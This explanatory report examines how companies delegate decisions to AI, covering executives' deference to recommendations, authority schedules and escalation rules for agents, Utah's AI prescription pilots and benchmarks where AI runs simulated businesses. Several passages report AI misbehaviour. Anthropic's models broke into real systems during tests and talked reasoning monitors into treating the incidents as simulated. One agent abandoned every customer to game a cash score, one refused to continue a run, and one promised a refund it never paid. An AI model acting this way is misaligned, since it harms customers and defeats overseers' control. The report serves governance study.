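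In a study by Garcia and colleagues, hotel managers changed the price of a given room and date about once a month, while the recommended price changed four times as often. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time. They were even more likely to copy large changes, doing so 95% of the time when the recommendation differed from the current price by more than 10%. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to limited attention, because a busy manager who can't ignore a large change may still not have time to work out an alternative.

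The algorithm's designer had a reason to exaggerate its recommendations, because exaggeration prompts busy managers to act sooner. The researchers estimate from their model that the algorithm recommended price changes about 20% larger than those it calculated to be best. Managers who clicked "accept" adopted the full change, including the exaggeration. When managers typed in their own prices, they moved them by only 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation, which suggests that they partly allowed for the exaggeration.

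More human control would not necessarily have helped. According to the same model, the managers' decisions reduced losses from wrong prices by only 1% to 2%, compared with never changing prices. Letting the algorithm set every price would have reduced those losses by 4% to 36%, mostly because it could act more often. A room price is an operational decision that a hotel can reverse the next day. If a company used the same one-click design for store closures, it would save little time, and a mistake copied from the algorithm could be permanent.

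### Loss of skill

People who stop doing a task may lose the ability to check it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls this "expertise atrophy" and warns that specialists who always defer to an AI system could become unable to challenge it when it fails or meets an unfamiliar case. This is a philosophical argument, and there is little evidence for it among executives.

The closest evidence is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older field experiment on 181 professional recruiters. Recruiters who worked with a weaker AI learned to use it better and improved over time. Those with a stronger AI did not improve, according to Ethan Mollick's account of the experiment. But failing to learn over 44 job applications doesn't show that people would lose a skill built up over twenty years.

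If executives do lose skill, the consequences could be sudden under Huang and colleagues' model. An executive whose ability to spot errors falls below a certain level has no reason to check at all, and then gets no more practice. The next generation may be worse off. A property director who spent ten years visiting stores can probably recognise a strange list of store closures, but a successor who has only ever reviewed the AI's lists may not.

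### Blame for overruling the system

Executives also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment in which people made decisions after seeing an AI recommendation, and managers then set their bonuses. Managers cut the bonuses of people who had overridden the AI, even when the override led to a better result, according to BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions*, which doesn't include the size of the cuts. Managers' access to the recommendations varied from all to none, according to ResponseSource.

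Even a moderate difference in blame can change a decision. Suppose a director will lose one unit of reputation for following bad AI advice and three for overruling good advice. A director who is 60% sure that the AI is wrong expects to lose 0.6 units by following it and 1.2 by overruling it. Overruling is safer only when the director is more than 75% sure, so a director who is between 50% and 75% sure will approve a recommendation that is probably wrong.

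The way a company describes its AI may add to this. In the subgroup of Wiles and colleagues' experiment where the "AI employee" label lowered scores, it also made managers assign about nine percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and eight more to the AI. One manager told the researchers that nobody would penalise the AI for a mistake, "but it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." (The law may see it differently.)

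Managers in this subgroup were also more likely to ask for someone else to review the documents (72%, compared with 50% for the "tool" label). This could be a sensible precaution, but if the next reviewer assumes that the first one checked the document, it can collect several signatures without anyone reading it closely.

### The case for deferring

It is often right to check a good adviser less. Lange sets out an argument from track records for what philosophers call preemption, or replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict. If a system reliably outperforms a person, that person will be right most often by adopting its answer. Mixing in their own view will make them less accurate, as it did in the Kickstarter contest.

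Dell'Acqua's experiment may support deference to AI, though many people cite it as a warning about overreliance. Recruiters in the experiment judged applicants' mathematical ability, for which Dell'Acqua had objective scores. Those with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate choices than those with the weaker one.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated accuracy figures from the paper's results. Recruiters got about 72% of cases right alone, 75% with an AI that was 75% accurate, and 74% with an AI that was 85% accurate. The difference that drew attention, between the results with the two AIs, was about one percentage point. Recruiters with the better AI could have gained eleven points by accepting all its recommendations, so on this reading they deferred too little.

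Lange rejects full deference, partly because people may assume that an AI has already considered everything they know. His alternative is to defer to a proven system by default, except in four cases:

- the question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

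This is a good rule for a hotel price but harder to apply to strategy, where a system can't easily build a track record. Lange himself thinks few current systems would qualify. The exceptions also require some work from the person who defers. A property director who has stopped visiting stores won't know that a new housing estate is going up beside store 212, so the exception for independent knowledge will never apply.

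Executives have always approved work that they could not redo themselves. A chief executive who signs off a tax structure or an engineering plan relies on staff, and Aghion and Tirole note that top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Relying on AI is similar in that respect, but an executive can ask a tax director how sure they are and watch the reaction, and the director's career depends on the answer. An executive can also ask a chatbot for its confidence level, but the chatbot faces no consequences if the answer is wrong.

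### When people reject good advice

People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, a tendency called algorithm aversion. MIT Sloan describes research in which employees who allocate stock overruled an algorithm because they believed they understood how it worked. Overruling it led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

In another experiment, described in UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, managers resisted an algorithm that gave their staff low ratings. Letting them adjust the final score didn't make them more willing to use it, but letting them adjust how the algorithm calculated the score did. De Véricourt, quoted by ESMT Berlin (2023), thinks mistrust may not be the only cause of bad overrides. People may also fail to learn how to use a machine well if they judge it only by whether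 its predictions came true.

The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Managers in the ratings experiment resisted when they disliked the result. This suggests that people accept advice unless they already have a view. An executive team may spend an hour defending the store where the chief executive started out, then approve the other 22 closures in five minutes. The record of that meeting would show a vigorous debate, although nobody had examined most of the list.

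### One model for every department

Departments make different mistakes, which gives companies that rely on staff work an easily overlooked safeguard. Suppose that finance, property and operations each miss a false assumption 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss it in one case in a thousand, but if they all accept the same AI model's output, that may rise to nearly one in ten.

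Aghion and Tirole's model of an overloaded boss assumes that subordinates' tasks are independent. An executive can then reasonably approve most proposals unread, because a bad proposal from the property department doesn't make a bad one from finance more likely. This assumption fails when departments use the same AI model. If the AI overestimates online sales, the same error may affect the closure list, the budget and the marketing plan, so that each appears to confirm the others.

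Sharing a model across departments also weakens Lange's exception for cases where a comparable authority disagrees. The executive sees three departments agree and reasonably takes this as strong evidence, but all three may be relying on the same model output. Asking the same chatbot to check the result adds very little evidence.

Buying a second model from another supplier should help, but perhaps less than a company would hope, because seven leading models differed noticeably on only one of seven strategic choices in the trials on fashionable advice. A regional manager who has visited the store is a more independent check, though the visits will look like a waste of money in any year when the manager and the AI agree.

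## How is authority handed over in stages, and what limits it?

A company can decide in advance what an AI system may do, so that authority doesn't drift to the system by habit. Many companies already do this for their staff with a delegation-of-authority schedule, which sets out who may commit the company to what, up to what amount and with whose consent. A store manager might approve repairs up to a few thousand pounds and a property director might approve a new lease, while acquisitions go to the board.

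The agenda of the UMC Governing Board (2025), which oversees a public hospital in Las Vegas, has a typical example of staged authority. Under one item, the board would approve a contract for blood-oxygen sensors itself but let the chief executive sign future amendments of limited size, "within his delegation of authority".

### A delegation schedule for an AI agent

Suppose the retailer with 400 stores wants an AI agent to manage some of its leases. Its schedule could look like this, with invented amounts:

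| Term | Property director | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Negotiate, renew and end store leases | Renew leases on standard terms; end a lease only if the store meets the board's closure rule |
| Spending cap | £500,000 per lease | £100,000 per lease and £400,000 in any twelve months |
| Cases to refer | Anything above the cap | Anything above either cap, outside the standard terms or based on conflicting data |
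| Record | Signed contract and a short note | Every source, option and action, in a log the agent cannot edit |
| Expiry | When the director leaves the job | After six months, or sooner if the model or its tools change |
| Who can stop it | Chief executive | The property director, by name, or a named deputy |

The agent needs a cap on its total spending as well as on each lease. A director who signs fifty leases in a morning will attract attention, but an agent can do it unnoticed. With a cap only on each lease, those fifty could add up to £5 million.

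Expiry dates on authority matter more for software than for staff because an agent never resigns or retires. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that tie an agent to a responsible human owner and give it permissions for a fixed period. The owner can revoke the permissions early. Otherwise they lapse automatically, so an agent that everyone has forgotten does not keep its authority indefinitely.

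The schedule also has to cover cases where an agent passes work to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that ordinary software permissions, designed for fixed users and explicit requests, cannot handle this delegation, and proposes rules that limit how far access extends. For example, if the lease agent uses a second agent to read contracts, the second should be able to open those contracts but not email landlords.

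*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a more ambitious proposal from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a series of decisions that transfers authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. Each handover needs clear roles, boundaries and intent, and some way for the parties to establish trust. The framework covers delegation from people to AI, from AI to people, and from AI to AI.

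Tomašev and colleagues criticise existing methods for relying on simple heuristics that cannot adapt to changing circumstances. A schedule with fixed amounts has this weakness, since a £100,000 limit may be sensible one year and reckless the next. But a board can read a fixed limit and check whether the agent obeyed it. If the limits adjust automatically, someone has to check the adjustments too, so a board would probably do better to keep fixed limits and review them often.

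### Escalation rules

An escalation rule states which cases the agent must refer to a person. A rule based on an amount of money is easy to write and check. A rule to refer "unusual" cases is much weaker, because the agent has to recognise them.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) shows how to reduce this dependence. It covers a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The system refers a case to a physician if the case is too complex, the information conflicts or the patient may be having complications. Even if the AI has noticed nothing wrong, pharmacists can refer any renewal and patients can ask for a human at any point.

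The retailer could copy this by letting store managers and landlords send a case to the property director.

Referring more cases is safer only if the director has time to think about them. If an agent makes 50 decisions a month, a rule that refers one in ten sends the director five. If it makes 5,000, the same rule sends 500, and the director would end up approving them automatically. Before adopting a rule, the company can apply it to last year's decisions and count how many it would have referred.

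### Written limits and enforced limits

The company can instruct an agent never to pay more than £100,000, but that limit works only if the agent follows the instruction. The company can also set up its payment system to refuse larger sums, which works whatever the agent does, provided the system is set up correctly.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

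Anthropic concluded that its models had acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. The instructions had not listed which systems were off limits. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

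These tests were unusual because the models ran without their normal safeguards and, unlike a lease agent, had been told to attack something. But the people in charge relied on a limit that they had not tested and that did not exist, and a company could make the same mistake. The retailer can test its payment limit by using the agent's login to attempt a payment of £100,001 before the agent starts work and after every software change.

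Some limits are hard to enforce by restricting an agent's access. A payment system can block a transfer, but an email filter may not detect that a friendly message to a landlord amounts to a promise. There the company has to rely on written instructions and on someone reading the log, which should record the agent's actions as well as its explanations. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

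### When review is worth its cost

The company also has to decide which of the agent's permitted decisions a person should review first. Suppose that the AI makes an error with probability *p* and that an error costs *L*. A review costs *c* and stops a share *r* of errors, known as the catch rate. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review, it is (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*, plus the cost *c*. Review therefore pays when:

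*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* ÷ (*r* × *p*)

If the AI errs 2% of the time and a review costs $500, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors is worth using when an error would cost more than $31,250. For a reviewer who catches 20%, the threshold is $125,000.

This has an awkward consequence, because the worse its reviewers are, the fewer decisions a company should have them review. It may do better to improve the reviews. If an error would cost $100,000, a review with a 20% catch rate saves $400 on average, which is less than it costs. A review with an 80% catch rate saves $1,600, so it would still be a bargain at $1,000. (The company has to test its reviewers to learn their catch rate, since they may not know it themselves.)

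The formula also leaves out the good recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject. If they reject 5% of good recommendations and each of these mistakes costs $10,000, the average cost of a review rises by $490, and the threshold for the better reviewer rises from $31,250 to about $61,900. A low threshold also sends reviewers more cases, and their catch rate will probably fall as they get busier.

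### Why the formula fails for strategic decisions

The formula works well for thousands of similar decisions with moderate losses, such as refunds or stock orders. Most strategic decisions are rare, hard to reverse or dependent on one another, and each of these properties causes a different problem for the formula.

A company can't estimate the error rate *p* precisely when decisions are rare. After 300 stock orders without an error, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. With only five error-free store closures, the same confidence level gives an upper limit of 45%, so any threshold calculated from them is close to a guess.

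The formula doesn't work for irreversible losses because it uses averages, so one loss of $50 million counts the same as 500 losses of $100,000. A company can usually absorb the small losses and correct the system after the first few, but the large one may leave it unable to pay its debts.

The formula also doesn't distinguish scattered errors from errors with a common cause. Suppose an AI recommends closing 100 stores and each recommendation has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the company should expect about two, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten thousand. If all the recommendations depend on one assumption about online sales, there is a 98% chance of no errors and a 2% chance that all 100 closures are wrong. The average is two errors in both cases, but 100 wrong closures could ruin the company.

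A reviewer may find a flaw shared by many cases by checking only a few of them. If each review had a 20% chance of catching the flaw and the reviews were independent, ten reviews would find it 89% of the time. But the reviews often won't be independent, since a reviewer who accepts a flawed assumption for the first store will probably accept it for the tenth.

For decisions like these, a cap on total exposure is more useful than a threshold for review. The board needs to know how much the company would lose if every decision the agent made before the next review were wrong. In the retailer's schedule, the yearly cap limits exit costs to £400,000 whatever the error rate, although the company could also lose future profits from stores it should have kept.

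### Amazon takes its managers' hands off the wheel

In a well-known case, Amazon's retail business transferred authority from managers to software. Its managers used to forecast demand for products, decide how many to buy, and negotiate prices with suppliers. Software took over much of this work under an initiative called "Hands off the Wheel" (Spencer Soper, *Amazon's Clever Machines Are Moving From the Warehouse to Headquarters*, Bloomberg, 2018; Alex Kantrowitz, *How Amazon Automated Work and Put Its People to Better Use*, Harvard Business Review, 2020).

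At first, managers could easily override the software. The company later discouraged them from doing so, which gradually turned a recommendation system into a conditionally autonomous one. Many of the managers moved to other jobs, such as developing products.

These decisions suited delegation because Amazon makes them in huge numbers, learns within weeks whether it bought too much, and can change a price at once. Strategic questions, such as what to sell and whether to let other merchants compete with Amazon on its own site, are different in kind. The two accounts rely partly on former employees and give no error rates from before and after the change, so they show that such a transfer is possible but not how much it improved the decisions.

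In Athey, Bryan and Gans's model, staff search less hard for good options when an AI is likely to make the choice. A company should therefore leave a decision with an employee if the decision depends on what that search would uncover, even if the AI's choices are closer to the company's interests. Past sales probably contain most of the information a retailer needs to order batteries, so the retailer loses little if its buyer stops investigating. For a new fashion line, it may need the buyer to visit suppliers and notice what people are wearing, which the buyer might not bother to do if software made the choice.

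### Predicting what the AI will choose

A company that relies on this reasoning has to know how closely the AI's choices match its interests, and people tend to overestimate the match. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), He, Shorrer and Xia asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make nine economic choices and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

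| Choice | People chose | People predicted for the AI | GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens out of 100 to give to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens out of 100 to bet on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens out of 200 to bet on a 50% chance of getting 2.5 times as much | 92 | 97 | 123 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally, so generous people predicted a generous AI. Participants with more experience of AI did not predict its choices more accurately.

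He and colleagues model how this bias affects delegation. In their model, the loss from letting the AI decide grows with the square of the difference between its choice and the right one. Across the nine problems, people perceived roughly 15% of the difference between human and AI choices, so they would expect only about 2% of the true loss (0.15 squared). If delegation would really cost a company £1 million, an executive with this bias would expect it to cost about £22,500, and might delegate to avoid a week of study that would have been well worth doing.

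Improving the AI can even leave such people worse off. They don't use it while its choices look strange, but once they look somewhat better, they delegate too much to a system that still isn't good enough.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers had it answer without reasoning first. They also told it nothing about the user's preferences, whereas a company can state in the agent's instructions how much risk it will accept. To test this description, the retailer could write ten imaginary lease cases and have its directors predict the agent's decision in each. If they predict badly, they aren't ready to delegate those decisions.

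### Utah's prescriptions

Utah has published more than most companies about how it hands authority to AI. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. Doctronic's refill pilot, which started earlier in 2026, has similar stages.

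| Stage | Refills (Doctronic) | Acne (Nolla) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| AI issues prescriptions and physicians review every one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| AI issues prescriptions and physicians review a sample | 5–10% each month | A regular sample |

Accounts of the acne pilot differ on how often prescriptions are reviewed. ASCO AI in Oncology reports weekly sampling in the last stage, but the company says physicians will review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*).

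The important step is from the first stage to the second, because after it a physician can correct a mistake only once it has happened. This is usually acceptable for an acne cream, since the patient can stop using it, but correcting mistakes afterward would work badly for store closures.

Lund reports that Nolla's first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, and that to move to the next stage the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Other companies could adopt all of these conditions, but meeting the numerical ones is weaker evidence than it seems. A system that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run has a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement in its first 100 cases. Seeing no serious adverse events in 500 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, or one patient in 170.

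Whether a system passes can also depend on how "agreement" is defined. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When the first physician did not approve, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The system would meet a 95% threshold only on the second measure, so a company should choose its measure before it sees the results.

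Doctronic has not moved quickly through its stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update published after about three months, says a medical practitioner still had to authorise every request. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits. The slow pace is to the scheme's credit, because if every system advanced on schedule, the stages would not really be testing them.

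### Authority that users extend themselves

Many handovers have no formal stages because users can give an agent more freedom by changing a setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how this happens with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

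This is more encouraging than the drift towards automatic approval described earlier, but interruptions don't show that users catch the mistakes that matter. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Programmers can also run the software to see whether it works, which an executive can't do with a market entry plan. Anthropic cautions that oversight may shift more slowly where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

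The research also covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, perhaps because nobody wants to approve hundreds of small steps. Only 0.8% of all actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic warns that the model sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Almost half the actions were in software engineering, and the data end in early 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about executives today.

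Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. The company sells these agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its argument is reasonable for actions that can be undone. Requiring approval in advance is still safer for the 0.8% of actions that cannot be undone, and these are rare enough to make it practical.

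### What should move authority back

Most plans for staged delegation describe in some detail how an AI system gains authority, but only briefly describe how it loses it. Under Doctronic's draft agreement, the state's AI office or the company can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but an official may hesitate to close a whole programme over a moderate problem. A rule that sends the system back one stage, so that physicians again approve each prescription first, is easier to use.

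The retailer could return its lease agent to prior approval automatically if any of these things happens:

- the agent exceeds a limit or attempts to;
- reviewers find more than a set number of errors in a quarter;
- the supplier changes the model, or the company changes the agent's tools;
- the log has a gap that nobody can explain;
- the person named as able to stop the agent leaves.

A change of model is easy to overlook. In comments reported by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier significantly changes an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system received at the start. Nolla's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), partly addresses this by requiring all parties to consent in writing to changes to the approved plan. The retailer could ask its supplier for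 notice of every new version and rerun the imaginary lease cases before the agent uses that version.

A trigger based on errors needs enough reviews to work. Suppose that reviewers check 20 decisions a month and spot every mistake, and that two mistakes in a month trigger a return to prior approval. If the AI's error rate triples from 2% to 6%, that threshold won't be met in about two months out of three. The retailer could add up errors over several months, but the agent would keep making mistakes in the meantime. For a system that makes only a few large decisions, no realistic sample would be big enough, so its authority should depend more on the other triggers.

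Someone also needs the power to act on a warning. In April 2026 Utah's medical board urged the immediate suspension of the refill pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and the pilot continued. That was a fair answer at that stage, but it would no longer be true once the AI issues refills by itself. The medical board could only recommend a suspension. The office that had approved the pilot and the company running it could end the agreement. In a business, the executive who championed an AI agent may be similarly slow to stop it, so the company's board should give the power to stop it to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the project.

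Returning authority to people works only if some of them can still do the job. If the retailer dissolved its property team after the agent had run well for two years, it could still revoke the agent's access in a minute, but it might need many months to hire and train replacements. It could instead keep a small team that handles perhaps one lease in ten without the agent. This would cost more than full delegation, but it would preserve the team's skills and give the company human decisions to compare with the agent's.

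## What happened when AI systems ran businesses?

Some researchers have let AI systems make business decisions rather than just advise on them, mostly in simulated companies and occasionally in small real shops. In the simulations, a few of the best models now make money, but most lose it, and many do worse than simple fixed rules. The trials in real shops have produced memorable mistakes but very little financial information.

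### A game with human players

In 2024, researchers at Cambridge ran a business game in which 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, managed a virtual car company. GPT-4o played the same game. According to Mudassir and colleagues' article in *Harvard Business Review*, *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, but the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner. It responded badly to shocks such as a sudden collapse in demand.

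The result is now mainly of historical interest, but the game had human players. The larger tests of 2026 compare AI with fixed rules instead of people, so they can't show whether an AI system would run a company better than an executive would.

### A start-up run for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an AI agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. The simulation ends after 500 days, or earlier if the company runs out of money, and the score is the cash left at the end.

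The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can also search the company's records and write its own programs to analyse them. Each simulated customer subscribes only if the product is good enough for the price. The agent can't see each customer's threshold and has to infer it from indirect signs such as cancellations and complaints. Competitors keep raising customers' expectations, and money spent today may bring in revenue only weeks later.

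The first results covered ten models, with three runs each.

| Who ran the company | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | 2 |
| Fixed rules, no AI | $15.8 million | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $390,000 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $98,000 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $70,000 | 2 |
| Each of five other models | $0 | 3 |

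Twenty of the 30 runs ended in bankruptcy, and the median model had about $35,000 left after its best run. Ranking models by their best run hides how unreliable they were. For example, GPT-5.5 multiplied its money by 21 in one run and lost everything in the other two.

Chen and colleagues later added newer models. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best result, $47.15 million, and was the only model to finish above $1 million in more than one run. But one of its runs stopped because the model refused to continue. In the other two, an older model, Opus 4.8, handled some of the requests, so Fable 5 did not achieve that result alone.

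The fixed rules kept prices constant, concentrated advertising on a few customer groups and adjusted server capacity to recent use. They beat every model except Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But the researchers had tried many versions of the rules in the simulation and reported the best one, while each AI agent had to learn the market during its run. A real company can't rerun its market to find the best rules either. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a simple, steady strategy works well in the simulation than that a cautious manager would have beaten most of the AI models.

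All the runs also used the same random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's chance events, so the ranking might change in a different market. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a near-perfect player could finish with $2.2 billion, and Fable 5's best result was about 2% of that.

### How the agents lost money

Most of the agents used their tools correctly but failed to turn what they learned into a consistent plan. For example, one of five advertising channels worked best for each customer group, so an agent choosing at random would have put 20% of its spending into the right one. Most models did worse, although they had the sales records needed to find the best channel.

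The stronger models forecast their cash more accurately and detected competitors' product improvements sooner. Opus 4.8 wrote its own simulation of future sales, and GPT-5.5 searched old negotiations for clues about what customers would pay. Opus 4.7 mostly responded to setbacks by cutting spending. This kept the company in business in all three runs but left it with less than 40% of its starting cash even in the best one.

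Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and only GPT-5.5 made a profit. They conclude that the models struggle even with short-term goals, but a start-up with no customers may need more than 50 days to recover its first investments, so the shorter version could be harder in some ways. Removing the competitors made the task much easier, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from adapting to change.

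The software around a model also affects its performance. When the researchers ran models through Claude Code and Codex, two coding tools, the agents acted less often and earned less. A company that has tested an AI agent in one setup therefore can't assume the same model will perform as well in another.

Some agents failed because they didn't write down what they had learned. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a small contracting business for a simulated year, starting with $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finishing with an average of $1.27 million, but seven of the models lost money on average. About a third of the clients offered well-paid tasks that grew far larger once the agent accepted them.

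The agents could see only their last 20 turns and what they had written in a notepad. In two-thirds of the runs, they listed no clients to avoid in the notepad, and bad clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. A company could prevent much of this by giving its agent an automatic record of how each client's last job went.

### Another test called CEO-BENCH

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the name CEO-BENCH for a different test, in which a model plays a company's chief executive. The model receives the company's finances, its past decisions and the conflicting views of four advisers, who cover finance, technology, operations and marketing. It then decides how much capital to take from some business units and give to others, and a program scores the plan. Turing's company blog uses the same name for a third test, on tasks within a fictional company.

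Five models each attempted 13 scenarios once. Gemma-4-27B scored highest, averaging 73.9, and the median was 67.2. The main results compare the models only with one another. Nearly all the plans stayed within the company's constraints, but every model scored lowest on boldness, which measured whether the size of the shift suited the company's situation. Models that engaged more with the advisers' disagreements also tended to act less decisively. Other failures included following a single adviser and ignoring earlier decisions.

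These results are weak evidence about the best current systems because all five models were small or fairly old. Two models also scored about 86 on the scenarios meant to be hardest but only about 60 on the easy ones, which casts doubt on the scoring. Dai and colleagues suggest that extreme conflict gives a model clearer signals. Chance could also explain the gap, since there were so few scenarios and only one attempt at each.

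The advisers existed only as text in the model's instructions. A real finance chief can answer questions, form an alliance with another executive or threaten to resign, and a chief executive has to deal with that before spending any money.

### Eight companies in one market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies, each run by a different AI model, in the same market for 500 simulated days. This made it possible to study how the models' decisions affected rivals, which a simulation with only one company can't show. Each week the models set prices, ordered stock and chose how much to spend on marketing, research and service. They could see their own records and public information but couldn't message each other.

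Every company started with $500,000 in cash and some stock. Its score was its final cash, plus what the remaining stock would fetch in a quick sale, minus what the company was worth at the start. A score above zero means the company made money.

GPT-6 Astra made $117,000 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol made $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max made $8,000. The other five models lost money, and the median model lost about $117,000. A company run by fixed rules lost $47,000, less than any of those five models. Only 16 of the 216 companies in the main evaluation went bankrupt, but 145 finished with less than they started with.

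To measure a model's effect on its rivals, Yan and colleagues ran each market again with the fixed rules in that model's place. The other seven companies kept the same AI models, which could respond differently to the change. The researchers then used a simple identity:

change for the whole market = change for the model's own company + change for its seven rivals

| Model that replaced the fixed rules | Own company | Seven rivals combined | Whole market |
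|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,000 | +$350,000 | +$467,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$132,000 | −$221,000 | −$90,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$55,000 | −$518,000 | −$573,000 |

Astra and Sol had similar effects on their own companies but opposite effects on their rivals. Sol won more orders and spent more on marketing and capacity, and its rivals lost more revenue than they saved by cutting spending. Astra's rivals saved more than they lost in revenue. Yan and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but haven't tested it directly.

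Each average covers only three markets, and Astra's estimated effect on its rivals depends on what it is compared with. In one of those markets, the researchers also compared Astra with a company that never changed its initial policies, and the estimated effect on rivals changed from a gain of $170,000 to a loss of $152,000. Astra benefited its own company in both comparisons, so that finding is more reliable.

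Higher profits for every company wouldn't necessarily be a good result, because they could come from higher prices rather than less waste. CEO Arena doesn't measure how customers fare.

The main lesson for a real company is that tests on past data can miss how competitors will react. A retailer might check an AI pricing agent against last year's sales records, but those records show how rivals responded to last year's prices. If the agent cuts prices aggressively and competitors follow, the extra sales projected in the test may never appear.

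CEO Arena, from September 2026, is also the most recent of these tests. Models released since then do not appear to have public results on it or on Chen and colleagues' simulation.

### When the score is the wrong goal

Opus 4.8 had no customers left partway through its best run in Chen and colleagues' simulation. It had switched to what the researchers call "harvesting mode", cutting costs and conserving cash. The run still achieved the highest score of the original ten models because only the final cash counted, though a real board might reasonably object to losing every customer.

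An end date can make such behaviour sensible for the agent. Suppose the retailer puts an agent in charge of its 400 stores and judges it by cash after 500 days. A store that earns £1 million a year will bring in about £1.4 million by then. If giving up its lease would raise £2 million, the agent would score higher by closing the store, even if it would have earned £10 million over ten years. The board could correct this by adding the value of remaining stores and customers to the score, but someone would have to estimate that value, and the agent would have a reason to exploit any error.

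The goal given to an AI agent can also leave out honesty. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

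TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar but didn't pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters".

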